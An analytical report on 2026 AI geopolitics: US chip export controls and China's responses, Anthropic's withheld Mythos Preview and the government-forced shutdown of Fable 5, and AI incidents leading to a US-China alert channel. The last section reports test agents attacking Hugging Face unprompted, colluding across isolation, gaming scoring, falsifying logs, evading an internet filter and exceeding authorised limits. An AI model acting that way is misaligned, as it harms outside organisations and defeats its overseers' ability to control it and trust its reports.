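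The rule also tries to curb smuggling by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule could have a large effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which cites these estimates, notes that the effect depends on how thoroughly Washington enforces the rule. Inspectors can count the chips in a building more easily than they can trace who is using them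 through intermediaries.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. (A 2026 export order against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was separate.) The repeal gave China nothing new, because the US government had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the new licences as a more targeted replacement for the Diffusion Rule.

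### China's choice not to retaliate

On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry said the new rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese account of the meeting covered AI safety but left out chips, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* points out.

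On 24 November, the ministry extended China's suspension of the 2024 minerals ban to 27 January 2027. The suspension had been due to end on 27 November, so China could have retaliated without any announcement by letting it lapse. China makes 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), so the ban would have been valuable leverage.

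The extended suspension covered only one clause of the 2024 notice. The clause banning exports to American military users remained in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China's general licensing requirements also remained. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

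Beijing had several reasons to wait, all of which could disappear within a year. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Chinese officials saw the new rule as the work of one faction in Washington, which gave them a reason to stay close to Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump had also just helped Huang, who had resigned earlier that month, get his job back at Nvidia.

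The brief calm ended on 25 November, when Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods because of what it called excess manufacturing capacity. China reserved the right to respond. On 30 November China announced that exports of certain legged robots would require licences from 29 December. It said this was because the robots can do military work such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the move a tit-for-tat response to American limits on foreign robots in July, and reports that China shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026.

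It is unclear how many robots the licences will cover. A robot can need a licence because it weighs 80 kilograms with its batteries, moves at 20 kilometres an hour, or has radio communication, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). These criteria seem to cover almost every legged robot on sale, but the report also mentions an exemption for some two-legged ones, and UBTech, which makes humanoids, said the rules would not directly affect its business. China also restricted the software and know-how, which suggests it wants to keep its lead as well as protect its security.

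Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The truce ends on 10 January 2027. According to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), letting it lapse would bring back China's wider rare-earth controls, an extra 24 percent Chinese tariff on American goods, port fees and sanctions on American companies.

### Suspension, repeal and self-sufficiency

At the start of December 2026 the main export controls stood as follows:

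| Measure | Announced | Position |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on AI chips for China | October 2022, later extended | In force, relaxed for the H200 and slower chips |
| China's licences for gallium, germanium and graphite | 2023 | In force |
| China's ban on selling certain minerals to the US | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Never enforced; mostly repealed in November 2026 |
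| China's licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US licences for chip-design software | May 2025 | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| US licences for overseas data centres | November 2026 | In force |
| China's licences for legged robots | November 2026 | Start on 29 December |

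A government that wants to restore a repealed measure has to adopt it again, and may face new opposition. A suspended measure returns automatically on a known date, so companies that depend on the other country have to plan for it.

An invented example shows why this matters for self-sufficiency. Suppose a certain amount of computing costs a Chinese company 10 with American chips and 14 with Chinese ones. The 14 consists of 6 for building the factory and 8 for making the chips.

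1. Without a ban, the company buys American chips and nobody builds the factory.
2. Under a ban, it pays 14 for Chinese chips, so somebody does build the factory.
3. When the ban ends, the 6 is already spent. The factory can sell at any price above 8, so it can undercut the American chips at 10.

Even a full repeal therefore does not bring back the old market, but it does affect whether anyone builds a second factory. Suppose American chips are priced at 10, buyers lose 20 if a ban cuts them off, and they see a 25 percent chance that a suspended ban will return. The expected cost of American chips is then 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 15, so a new Chinese factory selling chips at 14 is still worth building. If a repeal lowers the chance to 5 percent, the expected cost falls to 11 and the second factory is not worth building.

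The example ignores quality, and Chinese companies have good reasons to prefer Nvidia's chips and the software that goes with them. But the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong show that Beijing will accept a real loss to protect its own chipmakers. The United States has acted similarly over minerals. In July 2025, after the rare-earth licences interrupted production at some car factories, the Defense Department guaranteed an American mining company, MP Materials, a minimum price for ten years, and that guarantee will continue even if China suspends its licensing rules.

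### Whether controls buy time or speed up the race

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. On this view, controls give Washington more time and something to bargain with. Chinese experts in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* say the curbs will not hold back China's AI. Many Western critics go further and think controls make China race harder.

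Some evidence supports the claim about time. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong number three times as many, and each is faster than Huawei's best chip of 2025. Huawei has expanded since then, but Chinese companies would hardly rent so much computing abroad, or buy smuggled chips, if they had enough at home. Nobody can say how many months the controls have delayed them, because nobody can observe how they would have done without the controls.

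The evidence on bargaining is less favorable to the United States. China used its minerals to get the affiliates rule suspended within about six weeks. The United States won back rare-earth supplies with its software restriction, but its main chip rules have not brought a comparable concession from China. A control seems to give leverage when the other side feels the shortage within weeks and has no substitute. Chip limits work slowly, which gives the targeted country time to build factories.

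The controls can't have started China's effort to make its own chips, because Beijing set up a national fund for the industry in 2014. But after 2022, private Chinese companies that had been content to buy from Nvidia had to take domestic suppliers seriously. This push towards self-sufficiency is different from a race to build a human-level agent, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in that race at all. But a country with its own chips could join it later, and Washington would then have no supply to cut off.

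Both readings are partly right, because the controls have probably slowed China in the 2020s and made it harder to slow in the 2030s. That tradeoff makes sense only if the United States expects the decisive years to come soon or uses the time it gains to negotiate.

### What would change with a sudden release

The chip contest has unfolded over four years, with months between most of the big moves, and has involved physical goods that customs officers could stop. A human-level agent might appear in the space of a week. Stopping chip exports would do little to a rival that already had such an agent, since it could run copies on the chips it owned. Cutting off rented chips would work much faster, and the November rule has given Washington a legal basis for trying.

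China could also escalate quickly by ending its suspensions of export controls early or letting them lapse, which would soon leave American manufacturers short of gallium and rare earths. Both governments now have drafted measures and officials who know how to apply them, which neither had in October 2022. The suspensions maintain the truce until each deadline, but in a sudden crisis they would also let either government escalate within hours.

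The calm of late 2026 also depended heavily on the two presidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to step into every dispute. The two governments have set up a Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, but it deals with tariffs and farm goods, and they have no similar body for chips.

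## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: one model withheld, one recalled

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, to the general public. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5, and the company shut the model down worldwide. Customers got it back on 1 July.

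The shutdown is the closest anyone has come to recalling a highly capable AI system. But both models fell well short of a human-level agent. Fable 5.1, a slightly later version, scored only 18 percent on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept the work. The two events are therefore good evidence of how governments react to a new capability and how fast a company can withdraw it, but they reveal little about mass unemployment.

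### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed on 7 April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all of them without human guidance. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

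Outsiders could not check most of these claims, and Anthropic had a product to sell. But the developers of the affected software had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, so at least those were real. For many of the others, Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints, which kept the flaws secret but would let the company prove later that it had known about them.

Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven large organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before other companies built similar models.

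ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* notes that Anthropic attributed some of the model's hacking skill to general improvements rather than deliberate training. If that is right, a rival that keeps making its models better at programming may get the same ability without trying to.

### Alarm over a model the public never had

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks at short notice. They summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, among others, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted the banks to prepare for attacks by people using models like Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said afterwards that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until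 officials "have figured everything out", though Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision.

The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. Four days later Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model, Source Says* (2026) reported that the European Central Bank was preparing to question the banks it supervises. Officials at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had come to discuss a war and an energy shock, but they were also worried about Anthropic's unreleased model.

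All of them were responding to the discovery that a capability existed, not to an attack. That discovery alone brought bank chiefs to the Treasury the same day. But the response was mainly meetings and questions, and some of the alarm faded quickly. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England declared British finance "prepared" for such models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

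### Unequal access becomes a grievance

Banks outside Glasswing had a practical reason to resent their exclusion. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Frank Elderson, a senior banking supervisor at the European Central Bank, said attackers could now do this within 30 minutes, according to *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*. A bank that takes weeks to install updates may therefore be in more danger just after a patch appears than before. Elderson called the lack of access unfortunate but told banks it did not excuse waiting.

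In late April Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access to Mythos, because European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker with a comparable model, The Next Web reported. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter in Brussels. According to *Eurogroup Demands Mythos Access As Anthropic AI Finds OS Zero-Days*, no government, regulator or bank in the euro area had the model, and the White House had blocked Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations. The European Parliament held a session on Mythos on 6 May without Anthropic, which said the invitation had come too late. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own model for finding flaws, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

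At the end of May, British banks still had no access, although Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The wider access that allies wanted made Washington more nervous. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. American officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. Some news reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

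Chinese organisations had no access, but few of the Chinese commentators ChinaTalk translated doubted Anthropic's claims, and one security researcher thought it sensible to let large companies fix their systems first. Founder Park, a site for entrepreneurs, was more cynical. It joked that Anthropic could now sell protection to the highest bidder, and worried that leading companies would stop selling their best models, so that weaker competitors could no longer learn from them.

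China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese security companies could not see the flaws Mythos had found, even though Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the affected software. The analysts said the security companies would have to look for the flaws themselves, leaving their customers exposed for longer.

This resembles Jervis's security dilemma. Glasswing was a programme for repairing software, and a repair to an open-source program protects Chinese users too once they install it. But the same model can be used for attacks, and Beijing couldn't see how Americans were using it. Anthropic also argued in its announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which can't have reassured Beijing.

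### Fable 5 from launch to return

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers could give the government a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. The same day, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a Mythos-class model and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Anthropic made a Mythos-class model generally available a week later.

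Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange. If a request looked like hacking, they blocked it and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well. Someone who got slightly past them would therefore probably reach only harmless material.

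The first complaints were about Fable 5's hidden limits on helping people build advanced AI models. By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the limits visible, Fortune reported.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that the classifiers should have blocked. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to Bessent. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Jassy may not have expected what followed.

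On Friday 12 June the government telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still running at 5:21 p.m., when a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

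Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. On 26 June Lutnick let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model.

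Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, though it also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards, to tell them about serious bypasses and misuse, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

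### Two accounts of 12 June

The two sides still disagree about why this happened. Anthropic gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave another on social media, which Fortune reported. Unnamed people on both sides gave more details to Axios, Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) and Reuters, whose report iTnews published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

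| Point in dispute | Anthropic's side | The government's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Officials knew the date, helped test the safeguards and approved the release | Officials had made clear that this launch would be the first test of the new executive order |
| First contact on 12 June | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details | Officials had talked to the company for hours that morning |
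| Anthropic's response | It never refused to fix anything | Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model |
| The bypass | Minor, and weaker models could do the same | It gave access to abilities that threatened national security |

The public evidence about the bypass favours Anthropic, but all of it came through the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic gave her and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic later tested eight other models, several of them much weaker, and all eight could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in the report. Anthropic also wrote that government researchers had found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The government has not published evidence for its own view.

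Officials may have worried more about future bypasses than about this one. Anthropic admitted that someone would probably eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. If a model is dangerous enough, a small flaw in its safeguards can justify caution even when the flaw hasn't let anything harmful through. But by that standard no company could release such a model, since nobody knows how to make safeguards that can't be bypassed.

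It is harder to judge who refused what. An official might think it fair to ask a company to fix a model or withdraw it. But Anthropic took more than two weeks to get a new classifier accepted, so from its perspective a 90-minute deadline left only withdrawal. The two sides also had little trust in each other. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

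### How much the return restored

The government fully withdrew its order instead of suspending it, and Anthropic responded with new safeguards and promises. That is a better outcome than most of the measures in the chip contest have had. But the return of Fable 5 did not restore the situation of early June.

Before the order, American companies had assumed that letting foreigners use software over the internet did not count as exporting it. The Commerce Department had supported this assumption in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick treated such use as an export, and he withdrew the order before anyone had to settle whether this was legal. He kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts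 restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A company planning its next release therefore has to treat the withdrawn order much like a suspended one.

The restrictions also spread to a competitor. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't think this process was optimal. The restrictions were easier for Anthropic to bear once a competitor faced them too, but the episode ended with more government control over releases than it began with.

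Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off a model a "kill switch" and urged the EU to develop its own AI. Foreign members of Glasswing had another reason for distrust, because when the controls on Mythos 5 formally ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over when those members could regain access.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but published a 244-page description of its abilities and tests, so anyone who had doubted that an AI system could find such flaws, including competitors, now knew that one had. About five weeks later, OpenAI was offering the EU a model for similar work. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

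Nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of its successor, to the public. It still offers Fable models to everyone and less restricted Mythos models to organisations it has vetted. The price of Mythos models has also fallen, from a planned $25 per million input tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text) for Mythos Preview to a starting price of $8 for Mythos 5.2.

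### Hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within five hours because customers could use the model only by sending requests to computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, it could not have recalled them.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already copied them. Glasswing restricted access more effectively because its partners could use Mythos Preview without holding the weights. But anyone who stole the weights from Anthropic could have run the model without its approval, even if Anthropic had shut down the service.

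Publishing a model's weights also gives up most of the safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers were separate systems on the host's computers, so someone running their own copy of the model could leave them out. A developer can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but others can train it to stop refusing. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported doing this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies, whereas Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse.

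A hosted model can therefore be recalled, but only until someone publishes an equivalent. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models with published weights trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months. Anthropic's tests in June suggest that the lag is short for simple tasks. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has published the weights of its main models, could find the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. The lag is probably longer for the most difficult hacking, a rare skill that an average across many benchmarks barely reflects. Developers may also decide not to publish a model that has this skill.

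The delay is valuable only if defenders use it. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. If maintainers could repair 1,000 a month, they would need more than ten months to finish, and more than 7,000 flaws would remain if an equivalent model became public after three months. A longer delay would help, but so would paying more people to make repairs, which a government can do without anyone else's agreement.

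### If hospitals or banks had depended on the model

The recall caused fairly little disruption because Fable 5 was only three days old and customers had hardly had time to build anything around it. Anthropic's other models also kept working, so a programmer who lost Fable 5 on Friday night could go back to Opus 4.8.

A year of use would have changed this. By then, a hospital might have relied on the model to check prescriptions and write discharge letters, and let go most of the clerks who used to do this work. It would have had less than five hours' notice of the recall, on a Friday evening. The weaker model might manage the letters, but if the hospital had chosen Fable 5 because weaker models made too many mistakes with prescriptions, it would have no safe substitute for checking them.

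Something similar happened in February 2024, when hackers attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processed about 15 billion American medical transactions a year. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected the systems to contain the attack, and the main services took weeks to restore. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, including delays in authorising treatment. Change Healthcare handled mostly claims and payments, so losing an AI agent that took part in treatment would probably disrupt care more.

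Dependence on a model also raises the level of danger needed to justify recalling it. Suppose a flawed model could cause $10 billion of damage if left online. A shutdown that costs $10 million is worth ordering if it removes more than a 0.1 percent chance of that damage. If the shutdown costs $1 billion because banks and hospitals need the model, the chance has to exceed 10 percent. A government that would have acted on a report like Amazon's in the first week might reasonably do nothing on the same evidence a year later.

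It could also exempt the users who would suffer most, as Lutnick did on 26 June for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. An exemption works when the danger comes from a few bad users, but it would not help if the agent itself were misbehaving, because such an agent could do the most harm in hospitals and banks.

Dependence on Claude is growing. Anthropic has announced partnerships to put it into systems that banks and airlines rely on, and into healthcare and government work. Fable 5.2 scored 41 percent on the Remote Labor Index, more than twice Fable 5.1's score, so customers can hand over more work. Regulators have been slow to respond. Britain has a regime for supervising outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In April a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into that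 regime by the end of 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Regulators could require hospitals and banks to have a second supplier, practise working without the agent, and keep enough staff to do the most urgent tasks by hand. Each of these measures reduces the savings that firms bought the agent to get, so few firms will do enough voluntarily.

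A future recall might also cut off only foreign users. In June Americans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, and Americans' complaints were a reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Once they have such controls, the US government could cut off a hospital in Munich without disturbing one in Boston. The order would then affect American voters very little, so a president in a dispute with another country would find it much easier to give.

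## From the Hugging Face attack to a US–China incident channel, July–December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking skill when, without being asked, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The channel was still not working in mid-November.

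The US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI two months before the attack, so fear caused by the accident may explain only part of their cooperation.

### The attack

The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In an August review, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, adds that they falsified logs to hide their actions.

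More incidents soon came to light. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, and *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, also mentions several US government pages. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April.

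These incidents resemble a sudden release in that a capability reached the outside world before anyone had prepared for it. But OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, and the agents didn't put anyone out of work. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how governments handle accidents than of how they would handle a human-level agent that worked as intended.

### What the companies stopped

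Staff responded first, with a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and the industry soon adopted the title as its term for slowing down. The companies then paused several kinds of work, much of it reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
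| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External tests of hacking skill, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Nearly all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, with no end date |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI lost little time to its pauses. Six days after restarting the large run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just classified as its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

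News agencies disagree about what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to the agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had better safeguards, which leaves OpenAI to decide when the pause ends.

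On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving it lost OpenAI some revenue but disrupted far fewer people than recalling it after a year of use would have.

None of this was a reversal, because the companies kept the models they had already trained and everything they had learned from them.

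### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Trump had already said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios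 reported.

Altman's promise looks like the kind of reciprocity Osgood hoped for. But evaluators don't slow a company down unless it acts on what they find. Coordinating the pace would require a real sacrifice, and it would work only if the least willing competitor joined.

The accord of 29 September did not solve this problem. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that no court can enforce it. Meta was probably able to sign because none of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI.

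### The September agreement in two versions

Trump and Xi Jinping first agreed to hold government talks on AI at their meeting in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By 21 July, officials were planning to hold the talks in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July.

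Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US proposed notices of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Trump and Xi approved a channel at their Washington summit that week, and each government then published its own account.

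| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| The next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The incident channel | They agreed to establish one | The same |

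The American wording comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House also claimed that both presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This disagreement is mostly harmless, but it could cause trouble if an official argued that a fairly ordinary agent did not have to be reported because it was not a "super intelligence".

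Both accounts left out more important details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what a notice would contain. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

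The two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By mid-November, disagreements between the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department had slowed that work, as the Azerbaijani agency Report wrote in *Çin və ABŞ hərbçilər arasında potensial insidentlərin qarşısını almağa çalışırlar* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post.

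### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what he expected from the next round. He wanted the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, and to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

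Six days later, the alert channel was still not operating, and the two sides relied mostly on senior officials contacting each other directly, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

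This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the public wording comes from an interview and is imprecise. Bessent did not define a major action, so a cyberattack run by AI agents might not count. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds could arguably count as involved. Neither government could check whether the other was complying, because a missile launched by a program looks the same from the outside as one launched by a person.

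The understanding may still be useful because it gives officers in both countries a reason to object to proposals to remove the human from the process, and neither side has to give up a weapon it already has. In Fearon's terms, though, it is weak evidence of either side's intentions.

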